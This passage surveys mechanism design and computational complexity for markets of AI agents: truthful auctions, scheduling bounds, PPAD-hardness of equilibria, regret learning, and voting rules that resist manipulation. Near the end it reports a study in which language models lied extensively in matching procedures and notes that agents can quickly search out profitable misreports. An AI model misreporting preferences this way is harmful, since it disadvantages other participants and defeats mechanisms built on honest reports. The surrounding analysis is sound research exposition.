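When bidders may have any valuations, requiring truthfulness reduces welfare by at most a constant factor beyond the loss from limited computing time, provided the operator uses lotteries. Known truthful rules without lotteries do much worse, but it is unclear whether they have to. According to Qiu, researchers have proved gaps between deterministic truthful mechanisms and ordinary algorithms only in restricted settings, and those gaps are constant factors.

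AI has not settled the question either. As of early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-produced results in theoretical computer science, and none concerns truthful auctions.

The table uses a slightly weak sense of "truthful", common in this literature. In an auction with several rounds, honesty has to be a bidder's best strategy only when the other bidders act as some valuation would lead them to. Dobzinski and colleagues give the example of a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids in turn. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 10, and a rival has decided to bid 9 if it hears a bid of 10 and 0 otherwise. An honest bid wins at a price of 9, for a gain of 1, while a bid of 11 wins at a price of 0, for a gain of 10. No valuation would lead the rival to bid this way, but a user could program an agent to do it.

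Qiu proved that no deterministic mechanism that protects honest bidders against every possible strategy can guarantee a constant share of the best welfare with polynomial communication. This holds even for substitutes, for which VCG finds the exact optimum under the weaker standard. In that case, the proven ratio of the best welfare to the guaranteed welfare grows roughly as the seventh root of the number of items, m, which is about 7 for a million items before constants. If all bidders send complete sealed bids at once, they cannot react to one another, but the bids may be far too long.

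For two bidders with submodular valuations, Qiu also uses a lottery, which guarantees about 62% of the best possible welfare and makes honesty each bidder's best choice whatever strategy the other uses. Previously, no truthful mechanism with polynomial communication was known to guarantee more than 50%. The operator gives away some items at random, then asks each bidder how much each remaining item would add to its value. The bidder who names the higher amount for an item may buy it for the amount the other bidder named.

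### Scheduling, where honesty is costly at any speed

With unlimited computing power, truthful auctions need not lose any welfare, because VCG finds the best allocation. In Nisan and Ronen's scheduling problem, the goal is instead to finish the last task as early as possible. Here VCG runs a separate second-price auction for each task, and with n machines it can take up to n times as long as necessary. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a better ratio.

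Over the next two decades, other researchers raised Nisan and Ronen's lower bound of 2 only to 3. George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács then raised it to 1 + √(n − 1) in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) and proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). The proof applies even to mechanisms with unlimited computing time.

In the proof's bad case for ten machines, one machine, the hub, shares a task with each of the other nine. Only the two machines that share a task can do it in a reasonable time, and each of the nine needs an hour for its shared task. A truthful mechanism has a threshold for each task and gives the hub the task if the hub's time is below the threshold. Suppose the nine thresholds add up to nine hours and the hub's times are all just below them. If the mechanism gives the hub all nine tasks, plus a one-hour task that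 only the hub can do, the hub works for about ten hours. If the other machines did the shared tasks, everything would be finished in one hour.

Most of the proof shows that a mechanism cannot always avoid this by making the hub's thresholds depend on how many other tasks the hub takes. If every pair of machines shares enough tasks, there is some hub and choice of nine tasks for which the mechanism fails almost this badly.

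Lotteries can reduce the loss only by about half. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, November 2026) proves that no truthful lottery for n machines can guarantee a ratio below (n + 1)/2, even if honesty only has to maximise an owner's average gain. Generative AI helped develop the proof. The paper also gives a universally truthful mechanism whose ratio is n/2 plus terms that grow more slowly than n. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reaches the same lower bound by a different argument. In September, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis and colleagues, 2026) could rule out only ratios below about 0.086(n − 1) for universally truthful mechanisms. With ten machines, the best deterministic ratio is 10, the best known lottery achieves 7.5, and no lottery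 can guarantee a ratio below 5.5.

These results concern finishing times. An operator that instead wants to minimise the total work of all machines can use VCG without loss. The loss in finishing time also disappears if each owner has only one private number. Wang and colleagues note that when task sizes are public and only each machine's speed is private, truthful mechanisms can find the best schedule with unlimited computing power, and come as close to it as the operator wants in polynomial time. An operator of a computing market could therefore benefit from measuring task sizes itself instead of asking each owner how long each task would take.

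### Average cases and Bayesian honesty

All these lower bounds describe the worst case, and the inputs in the proofs are unlike most real bids. When submodular or XOS valuations are drawn from known, independent distributions, posted prices guarantee half of the best average welfare. That is not far below the 63% possible for submodular valuations with value queries when incentives are ignored. Selling to buyers one after another can lose up to half of the welfare even with a single item and honest buyers, so the sequential sale limits this guarantee, rather than the need for truthfulness.

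Rubinstein and Singla show that the operator can get arbitrarily close to this guarantee in polynomial time, with a number of samples that grows only as log log m for a given accuracy. The earlier method for known distributions prices each item at half its average contribution to the best welfare, which is hard to estimate from a few samples. If an item usually contributes 1 but contributes a million in one case out of 1,000, that method's correct price is about 500. A hundred samples will miss the rare case about nine times out of ten, and the estimated price will then be 0.50. Rubinstein and Singla instead adjust the prices in simulated sales until each item sells about half the time, which does not depend on how extreme the rare values are. However, each sample is a complete set of valuations that the operator can query, and a new market may have only past bids.

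Scheduling is also easier on average. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a result that VCG's ratio falls from n to the order of log n/log log n under certain assumptions about the distribution and symmetry of the machines' times. For 100 machines, this is about 3, ignoring constant factors.

The operator can also settle for Bayesian truthfulness, which only requires honesty to be each agent's best strategy on average, and convert ordinary welfare algorithms into truthful mechanisms with almost no loss of welfare.

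Suppose, for example, that a bidder's value for an item is 5 or 10, with equal probability. An algorithm gives the bidder the item with probability 0.6 if it reports 5 and 0.4 if it reports 10, averaged over the other bidders' reports. No payments can make the bidder honest at both values. But the operator can swap the reports, running the algorithm on 5 when the bidder reports 10 and on 10 when it reports 5. The average value the bidder gets from the allocation then rises from 3.5 to 4, and honesty is optimal if the bidder pays between 1 and 2 more on average when it reports 10 than when it reports 5. The algorithm still receives each value half of the time, so the other bidders' prospects do not change on average.

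For complicated valuations, the operator draws a set of stand-in valuations from the bidder's distribution. The bidder competes with simulated bidders for these stand-ins in a small auction, and the algorithm runs on the one the bidder wins. The operator can usually only estimate each stand-in's worth to the bidder by running the algorithm many times, and estimation errors can bring back a small incentive to lie. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) removes this incentive completely by adapting a technique that uses flips of a coin of unknown bias to simulate another coin whose bias is an exact function of the first coin's bias. The conversion runs in polynomial time and works for welfare maximisation in general, including valuations with many bundles.

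The conversion avoids the worst-case limits on truthful auctions by relying on the distribution. It therefore suits markets with many past transactions and stable demand better than new markets where agents and their users change quickly.

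## Predicting behaviour when equilibria are hard to compute

Under a truthful rule, an agent can bid well without predicting its rivals' bids, but many markets use other rules. Most online advertising exchanges, for example, run first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder who bids its true value gains nothing. To estimate the welfare or revenue of such a market, a designer has to predict how agents will bid. Economists usually compute an equilibrium and assume that the participants play it.

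Assuming that agents will play an equilibrium is reasonable only if they can find it. Whether they do so by reasoning or by trial and error, they have to carry out a computation. If no feasible computation finds the equilibrium, there is little reason to expect agents to reach it, however well they reason. The computer scientist Kamal Jain made this point about markets, saying that they cannot reach an equilibrium that a laptop cannot find.

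### Nash equilibria and how to search for them

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best choice given the other players' strategies. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player picks its action at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

Suppose two agents each have time to enter only one of two second-price auctions. Item A is worth 6 to either agent and item B is worth 4. An agent that enters an auction alone gets the item for nothing. If both enter the same auction, the price rises to the item's full value and neither gains. In one equilibrium, the first agent enters A and the second enters B, and in another they swap. Welfare is 10 in both. In a third equilibrium, each agent enters A with probability 0.6. An agent that enters A is then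 alone 40% of the time, and one that enters B is alone 60% of the time, so both auctions offer an average gain of 2.4. But the agents often enter the same auction and leave the other item unsold, so average welfare is only 7.6. The designer's forecast therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents reach, which the auction rules don't determine.

In larger games, even finding one equilibrium is difficult. A strategy's support is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. Given both players' supports, the probabilities follow from linear equations and inequalities, because each player must be indifferent between the actions in its support and must not prefer any other. Finding the right supports is the hard part. A player with 20 actions has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 possible supports, so two such players have about 1.1 trillion pairs. Checking a million pairs a second would take up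 to 13 days, or up to 36,000 years with 30 actions each. In almost all games, the two equilibrium supports have the same size, which cuts the number of pairs for 20 actions to 138 billion, but the number still grows almost as fast.

Two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss are much easier, and linear programming solves them in polynomial time. Few markets are like this, because trade usually benefits both sides.

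### PPAD and the end-of-a-line problem

Standard proofs of NP-hardness concern problems that may have no solution, whereas every finite game has an equilibrium. Computer scientists therefore needed another way to explain this difficulty. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but may still be hard to solve.

The central problem of the complexity class PPAD is End-of-a-Line. The input is two programs, S (for successor) and P (for predecessor), which each take a node's name and return a node's name. Names are strings of m bits, so there are 2^m nodes. A line runs from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each node then has at most one line in and one line out, so the nodes form separate paths and cycles. The node whose name is all zeros starts a path. This path must end, because there are finitely many nodes and it cannot loop back on itself.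 The task is to find its end, or either end of any other path.

Following the path from the all-zeros node always leads to a solution, but with 70-bit names this could take 37,000 years at a billion steps a second. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method.

PPAD contains every search problem that a polynomial-time method can translate into End-of-a-Line. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, explains that two-player equilibrium belongs to the class because of the Lemke-Howson algorithm of 1964. This algorithm starts from an artificial position, changes one action at a time and stops at an equilibrium, so it follows a path like those in End-of-a-Line. In 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and separately Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, proved that a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve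 every problem in PPAD quickly. Chen and Deng showed that this holds even for two players. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is therefore PPAD-complete.

A designer may want to know whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding this is NP-hard, even for two players.

### Settling for approximate equilibria

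Real agents may not bother to deviate for a tiny gain. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, where payoffs range from 0 to 1, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Finding such an equilibrium remains PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink like one over a fixed power of the game's size.

For a constant ε such as 0.1, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a faster way to compute an approximate equilibrium in 2003. They imagined drawing a sample of actions from each player's equilibrium strategy. With N actions per player, a sample on the order of (log N)/ε² is enough to estimate every payoff to within ε, so the players are still in approximate equilibrium if they mix evenly over their samples instead. A computer can therefore find an approximate equilibrium by trying all samples of this size, in time N^(O((log N)/ε²)). For 100 actions and an ε of 0.1, however, (ln N)/ε² is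 about 460, which is more than the number of actions, so the limit on sample size rules out no supports. Ignoring constants, the method starts to help at about 650 actions.

Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε, the method is close to the best possible for two players if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD holds. This hypothesis is that End-of-a-Line takes time 2^n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the size of the two programs. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to values of ε that shrink as the game grows. The exponent (log N)/ε² is therefore nearly optimal for these values too, so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exponent.

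Polynomial-time methods leave large errors. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best guarantees are an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three, approaching 1 as the number of players grows. An ε of 1 is uninformative because any behaviour satisfies it. Even at 0.31, an agent could gain almost a third of the full payoff range by deviating, so the designer has little reason to expect it to keep to the computed strategy.

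Deng and colleagues also show that more players make the problem harder. For any ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time, again assuming ETH for PPAD. To prove this, they turn a two-player game into a larger one in which the average payoff is always low. Unless the players' strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player can earn close to 1 by switching to another action.

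### Equilibria in auctions

Auctions have more structure than arbitrary games, which sometimes makes their equilibria easier to compute. In a first-price auction whose n bidders have values spread evenly over the same range, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value in equilibrium. When the bidders differ, there is usually no formula. In 2023 Chen and Binghui Peng showed how to approximate equilibria efficiently when bidders share the same correct beliefs about one another and ties are broken evenly at random. They also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete under more general rules for breaking ties.

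Aris Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved in 2021 that approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bidders hold different beliefs about one another's values. This case is more relevant to AI agents, since agents from different companies will have learned about the market from different data.

Bidding is also difficult in simultaneous auctions, where each item has its own sealed-bid auction. An agent that wants several items, or any one of several, must bid in all the auctions without knowing which it will win. Second-price auctions are truthful for a single item, but generally not when several run at once. Yang Cai and Papadimitriou proved in 2014 that finding an equilibrium of simultaneous second-price auctions with uncertain values is at least NP-hard, even when the valuations are simple.

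### Prices that clear a market

Some designers prefer to predict prices instead of individual bids. Prices clear a market if each buyer can take its favourite bundle at those prices without any item running short and if every item left over has a price of zero.

Such prices are easy to find when the items are substitutes for every buyer. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that an ascending process with one price per item then finds them, because buyers still want the items they hold when other prices rise. If 30 items are worth at most 100 each and prices rise in steps of 1, the process ends after roughly 3,000 increases at most, and the final prices clear the market to within the size of the steps.

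If bidders don't treat the goods as substitutes, clearing prices may not exist. In the earlier example of three overlapping bids, P offered 10 for blocks 1 and 2, Q 9 for blocks 2 and 3, and R 8 for blocks 1 and 3. If P wins, block 3 is left over and must be free. Block 2 then has to cost at least 9 to deter Q, and block 1 at least 8 to deter R, so P would have to pay at least 17, more than its bid of 10. No prices clear the market if Q or R wins, either.

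Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen showed in 2015 that such failures follow from the difficulty of computing the best allocation. If clearing prices exist, they lead to an allocation at least as good as any that divides bids into fractions. In the example, the best welfare is 13.5 with fractions and 10 without, so no clearing prices exist. An operator can compute the best fractional welfare in polynomial time if agents can quickly say which bundle they would buy at given prices. If a type of market always had clearing prices, the two welfare values would always be equal, so the operator could compute the best welfare without fractions just as fast. But when each bidder wants only one bundle, computing that value is NP-hard, even though bidders can instantly say what they would buy. Unless P = NP, some of these markets must therefore lack clearing prices. The argument also explains why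 economists have struggled to find more flexible prices that exist in more types of markets, since such prices would seem to require new algorithms.

For divisible goods, such as shares of a computer's memory, clearing prices exist in many more markets but can still be hard to find. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which each buyer has a fixed budget and no other use for the money. Polynomial-time methods find clearing prices when each good has a constant value per unit, or when raising one price never lowers demand for another good.

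A cap on how much of a good a buyer can use removes this second property. Suppose a buyer has a budget of 60. It values A at 4 per unit but can use at most half a unit, and it values B at 1 per unit and can use any amount. At prices of 60 for A and 40 for B, it spends 30 on each good and gets 0.75 units of B. If the price of A rises to 80, it spends 40 on A and can afford only 0.5 units of B. Deligkas and colleagues show that finding clearing prices is PPAD-hard for buyers with such caps, even when all budgets are equal and demand for each good may differ from supply by up to a ninth of the supply.

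An operator could instead let buyers end up with slightly less than their best bundles. A polynomial-time method can give each buyer at least half of its best possible value by maximising the product of the buyers' values and choosing suitable prices. Deligkas and colleagues proved that getting arbitrarily close to the full value is PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. The conjecture is that certain PPAD-complete systems of constraints remain hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed share of them. An OpenAI model has since proved it, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection*. As *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains, the proof also implies that approximating equilibria beyond some fixed accuracy is PPAD-hard in Hylland-Zeckhauser markets, which assign places or tasks by giving participants budgets of artificial money.

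### Which lower bounds survive the end of ETH

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula whose clauses have at most three variables each. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0.

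On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that this is false, and Anthropic has a paper of the same date with its own disproof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that the new algorithms take time

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no constant c is small enough, but the difference is slight. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, the exponent equals n for 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2^256 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so the result does not speed up any practical calculation.

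The new algorithms do affect theorems that assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. SH rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1 − ε)), for any constant ε above 0, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Under SH, most bounds based on ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. One example is the problem of choosing the largest group of compatible bids from n bids. ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, while SH rules out exponents of n^(1 − ε). For 1,000 bids and an ε of 0.01, n^(1 − ε) is about 933.

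The bounds for approximate two-player equilibria rest on ETH for PPAD instead. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms do not directly contradict this hypothesis, because it already allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. The algorithms would have refuted a stricter version, with an exponent proportional to the number of logic gates in the two programs, because End-of-a-Line can be written as a 3SAT formula whose size is proportional to that number. For the same reason, ETH for PPAD would be false if SH were false.

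Some results on games did assume ETH itself. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used it to prove that no polynomial-time method can find an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest welfare. Such a method would solve 3SAT in roughly 2^√n time, which is far faster than the new algorithms and would contradict SH, so their result still holds under SH. Golowich proved a similar bound for free games, in which two cooperating players answer separate random questions. The proof uses ETH only to rule out exponents of the form m^(1 − η), where m is the number of variables and η is a positive constant, so SH should be enough here too.

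| Result | What it assumes | Status after the disproof of ETH |
|---|---|---|
| Exact two-player equilibrium is PPAD-complete | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Choosing winners in a combinatorial auction is NP-hard | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Approximate two-player equilibrium takes more than polynomial time | ETH for PPAD | Stands |
| The same, with the best dependence on a shrinking error | ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD | Stands, and PCP for PPAD is now proved |
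| Approximate equilibrium with near-best welfare takes more than polynomial time | ETH | Needs SH instead |

Limits on communication don't depend on any of these hypotheses. Deng and colleagues cite a theorem of Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein about games with many players, two actions each, and private payoffs. In the worst case, however fast their computers are, the players must exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of players before most of them are close to a best choice.

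### Agents that learn from repeated play

A designer does not need agents to reach a Nash equilibrium if simpler behaviour leads to good outcomes. Agents in advertising auctions bid thousands of times and can adjust to what worked. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every round. Several simple learning methods make average regret as small as desired, whatever the other agents do.

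One of them is Hedge. The agent starts by giving each of its N actions a weight of 1. In each round, it picks an action with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each action's weight by e^(ηg), where g is the payoff that action would have earned, between 0 and 1, and η is a small learning rate.

To bound the regret, compare the total weight with the weight of the best action. Let G be the agent's expected total gain over T rounds and G* that of the best fixed action. The logarithm of the total weight starts at ln N and grows by at most ηG + η²T/8. The best action alone ends with a weight of e^(ηG*), and the total cannot be smaller. Therefore

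G* − G ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives an average regret of at most √(ln N/(2T)). With 100 actions, the agent needs (ln 100)/(2 × 0.01²) rounds, or about 23,000, to bring this bound down to 0.01. The learning rate is then 0.04, so in each round an action that earns 1 gains about 4% in weight over an action that earns nothing. Having 10,000 actions instead of 100 only doubles the number of rounds needed, but lowering the bound to 0.001 multiplies it by a hundred.

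An advertising agent that bids 1,000 times a minute can complete 23,000 rounds in 23 minutes, while an agent that bids once a week would need more than 440 years. For 23,000 rounds to be enough, the agent also has to know what its other actions would have earned. In a sealed-bid auction, it can work this out if the operator publishes the highest competing bid. If it sees only the result of its own bid, it needs on the order of a million rounds for the same guarantee. A seller can still exploit the way an agent learns, even if the agent has low regret.

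If every agent has low regret, their joint behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no agent would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. Picking a past round at random gives a distribution over combinations of actions. An agent's average regret is the most it would have gained on average by committing to one action, so if no agent's average regret exceeds 0.01, no agent would have gained more than 0.01 on average by committing.

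In the example with items A and B, the agents might take turns, with one entering A while the other enters B. Each then gains 5 on average. An agent that always entered A would meet its rival there half the time and gain only 3 on average, and one that always entered B would gain 2. Alternating is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, with a welfare of 10. The mixed Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but its welfare is 7.6. A designer who knows only that the agents have low regret cannot predict which of the two will occur.

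The approach also works less well when present actions change future conditions, as when an agent spends from a limited budget. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that computing coarse correlated equilibria can be PPAD-hard in games that move between states, even if only one player controls the transitions.

### Welfare guarantees without finding an equilibrium

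A designer who cannot predict how learning agents will behave can sometimes still bound the welfare they lose. The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Roughgarden showed in 2009 that many proofs bounding this ratio for Nash equilibria also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, and so for agents with low regret. He called games "smooth" if such proofs apply to them. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos adapted smoothness to auctions in 2013.

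In a first-price auction of one item, let v be the highest valuation and p the highest bid from the other bidders. The bidder with value v could always bid v/2, and would gain v/2 if p were lower and nothing otherwise. Either way, its gain would be at least v/2 − p. An agent without regret does at least this well on average, and the seller's revenue is at least p. Welfare is the bidders' gains plus the revenue, so it averages at least v/2.

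The bidder can improve this to 63% by choosing its bid b at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − b). Higher bids gain less when they win, but the bidder chooses them more often, and the two effects cancel exactly. The average gain is then at least (1 − 1/e)v − p, and welfare is at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

In general, an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if each bidder i has a bid b*ᵢ, possibly random, that depends only on the valuations and satisfies, for all bids b,

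sum over i of uᵢ(b*ᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · R(b).

Here uᵢ is bidder i's gain, b₋ᵢ are the others' bids, OPT is the best possible welfare, and R(b) is the revenue. Welfare is then at least λ/max(1, μ) times OPT. The first-price auction has λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1.

The guarantee extends to any number of simultaneous first-price auctions if the bidders' valuations are submodular or, more generally, XOS. An XOS bidder has several lists of item values and values a bundle at the highest total that any list gives it. The bidder can take the list that sets the value of its bundle in the best allocation and use the random bid above for each item in that bundle, as if the item were worth its listed value. Its gain is at least (1 − 1/e) times the sum of the listed values, minus the competing bids for those items. Summing over all bidders counts each item's competing bid once, which gives the same 63%.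 With polynomially many value queries, no algorithm can guarantee more for submodular valuations, and truthful mechanisms guarantee far less in large markets.

The 63% depends on several conditions:

- The valuations must not contain complements. A firm that needs two blocks of computer time may win only one and pay for something useless, so it may bid too cautiously.
- Valuations must stay stable long enough for agents to learn. Otherwise the designer has to assume that agents find an equilibrium.
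- The agents' regrets count against welfare. Ten agents with an average regret of 0.01 reduce the guarantee by 0.1, on a scale where the most an agent can gain in a round is 1.
- Each agent must be able to run a learning method on its set of bids.

The last condition is a serious obstacle. With 30 items and ten possible bids on each, an agent has 10^30 combinations of bids. Hedge would need only about 345,000 rounds to reach low regret, but would have to update 10^30 weights each round. In 2016 Daskalakis and Syrgkanis proved that, unless fast randomised methods exist for every NP problem, no polynomial-time method achieves low regret in simultaneous second-price auctions, even for bidders who want just one item. They proposed a weaker goal, no envy, under which an agent does at least as well as it would have by buying any one fixed bundle at the average prices. XOS bidders can reach this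 goal in polynomial time if they can work out which bundle they would buy at given prices, and welfare is still at least a constant share of the optimum.

No general proof can improve the 63% bound, because George Christodoulou and colleagues constructed simultaneous auctions with submodular valuations that have equilibria whose welfare comes as close to the bound as desired. For a single item, Michal Feldman, Brendan Lucier and Noam Nisan proved that coarse correlated equilibria achieve at least 81% of the best welfare if no agent bids above its valuation. Without that condition, the guarantee stays at 63%.

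### Whether typical markets are hard

A common objection to these hardness results is that the games in the proofs look nothing like real markets, and the evidence partly supports it. In 2004 Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham searched first for equilibria in which each player uses only a few actions, and quickly found equilibria in most of the standard types of test game. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta later proved that a two-player game with random payoffs very probably has an equilibrium of this kind. The Lemke-Howson algorithm is also usually fast, although Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games on which it takes exponentially many steps.

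However, games with random payoffs don't model markets any better than the games in the proofs do. The hard games are also not isolated exceptions. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that slightly perturbing the payoffs at random does not make two-player games easy in general, unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised method. The hard cases also include simple markets, such as those where buyers have equal budgets and caps on what they can use.

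A designer can test the objection by running an equilibrium solver on valuations like those it expects. If the solver quickly finds the same equilibrium from many starting points, that equilibrium is a plausible forecast, although each agent knows less than the designer assumed and may not find it. If the solver fails or returns several equilibria with very different welfare, the designer should not promise users the welfare of any one of them. A guarantee for low-regret agents is safer in a market with frequent, similar auctions, because the operator can compute an agent's regret from past bids if it knows or can estimate the agent's valuation. In a market for occasional large contracts, agents don't have enough rounds to learn, so the case for a truthful rule is stronger.

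## Incentives for agents that cannot compute their best strategy

A truthful mechanism rules out gains from every possible lie, including lies that no agent could find in a reasonable time. Nisan and Ronen (2011) proved in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that a mechanism combining VCG payments with an inexact allocation method can be truthful only if it sometimes withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it.

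An operator facing agents with limited computing power could make useful lies hard to find, or let agents benefit from the lies they find while still reporting honestly. It could also tolerate small gains from lying, or choose a format in which agents can easily see that honesty is best.

### Making lies hard to find

This idea comes from voting, where payments cannot keep participants honest. Suppose several firms' agents rank four technical standards, A to D, and the firms adopt the winner. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for lying, unless it lets one voter dictate the result.

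Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how hard it is to find such a lie. Under many common voting rules it is easy. In a Borda count with four options, each ranking gives 4 points to its first option, then 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the other agents' rankings give B 8 points, A 6, and C and D 3 each. An agent that honestly ranks the options A, B, C, D raises A to 10 and B to 11, so B wins. The agent can instead put A first and fill each lower place in turn with any option that stays behind A. One result is the ranking A, C, D, B, which makes A win by 10 points to 9. With 100 options, this procedure needs at most 10,000 checks, even though the number of possible rankings has 158 digits.

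The procedure fails under second-order Copeland, a voting rule that chess federations have used. Each option scores a point for every other option that a majority ranks below it. The option with the most points wins, and ties go to the option whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving a harmless option up the agent's ranking can therefore help a rival that defeated it, so the agent can no longer fill the places one at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether any ranking makes a given option win is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows everyone else's ranking.

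Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) argued in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* that a mechanism that is hard to manipulate can outperform every truthful one. Conitzer (2006) presents the proof in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, using an artificial example without payments or lotteries. An operator picks a team of fixed size from a group in which some pairs refuse to work together. A team is compatible if it contains no such pair. The first of two clients may privately have a favourite team, and every possible favourite is as likely as having none. The second client's values are public.

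| Team chosen | Value to the first client | Value to the second client | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its favourite, compatible | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Its favourite, not compatible | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Any other, compatible | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any other, not compatible | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best truthful rule always gives the first client its favourite team. If the client has no favourite, the rule must choose a compatible team whenever one exists, because the client could otherwise get such a team by claiming it as its favourite. Welfare is then only 1, and the operator must solve an NP-hard problem to achieve it.

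Now suppose the operator picks an incompatible team when the client reports no favourite. The operator can do this easily by choosing any two people who refuse to work together and adding enough others to fill the team. The client would gain by naming a compatible team, but it has to find one first. If it succeeds, the outcome is as good as under the best truthful rule. If it fails, welfare is 2 instead of 1.

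This approach can fail because a rule can be NP-hard to manipulate even when most useful lies are easy to find, as Nisan and Ronen point out. In his thesis, Conitzer makes manipulation harder by adding a preliminary round in which options compete in pairs. Finding a useful lie is then NP-hard even under the Borda count, and harder still if the operator draws the pairs after the vote. But these are also worst-case results, and Conitzer argues that no voting rule can be hard to manipulate in most cases if it has a property that common rules showed in experiments.

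AI agents further weaken the protection that comes from the difficulty of finding a useful lie. Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings, and an agent that tests a million a second can try them all in four seconds. Fifteen options would take 15 days, but an agent doesn't need to try every ranking to find one that helps. A developer who writes a good search program can also give it to every customer. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language models lied extensively in matching procedures that reward lying, including one in which people often feel safe telling the truth.

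In the team example, a better search by the client makes the outcome no worse than it would be under the truthful rule. Most rules have no such safeguard, and users with stronger agents would gain at the expense of the rest. An operator should therefore treat computational hardness as at most an extra obstacle to manipulation. Keeping votes secret until the end probably helps more, since the agent in the Borda example needed to know the other totals.

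### Letting agents test a lie without telling it

Nisan and Ronen's alternative relies on the fact that, under VCG payments, the only reason to lie is to steer an approximate method to an allocation with higher welfare, measured by the bidder's true valuation and the others' reports. In their second-chance mechanism, the agent can propose such an improvement openly:

1. The operator publishes its allocation method and a time limit.
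2. Each agent submits its valuation and an appeal, which is a program that reads everyone's reports and may propose a changed set of reports.
3. The operator runs the method on the real reports and on each proposed set. It measures the welfare of every resulting allocation by the real reports.
4. It chooses the best of these allocations and calculates VCG payments from it.

In the earlier auction of two blocks of computer time, the greedy rule gave both blocks to P, who bid 10 for them, although serving A and B would have been worth 13. With VCG payments, P did better by bidding 9 and losing.

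Under the second-chance mechanism, P can report 10 and use an appeal to ask the operator to also run the greedy rule as if P had bid 9. The two resulting allocations are worth 10 and 13 according to the actual reports, so the operator chooses the second, which serves A and B. P pays nothing, A pays 4 and B pays 3, as they would under VCG with an exact solver.

The appeal is also safer for P than the lie. Suppose A bids 6.80 and B bids 2. If P bids honestly, it wins, pays 8.80 and gains 1.20, while a bid of 9 would lose to A. With the appeal, the operator compares 10 with 8.80 and keeps P as the winner.

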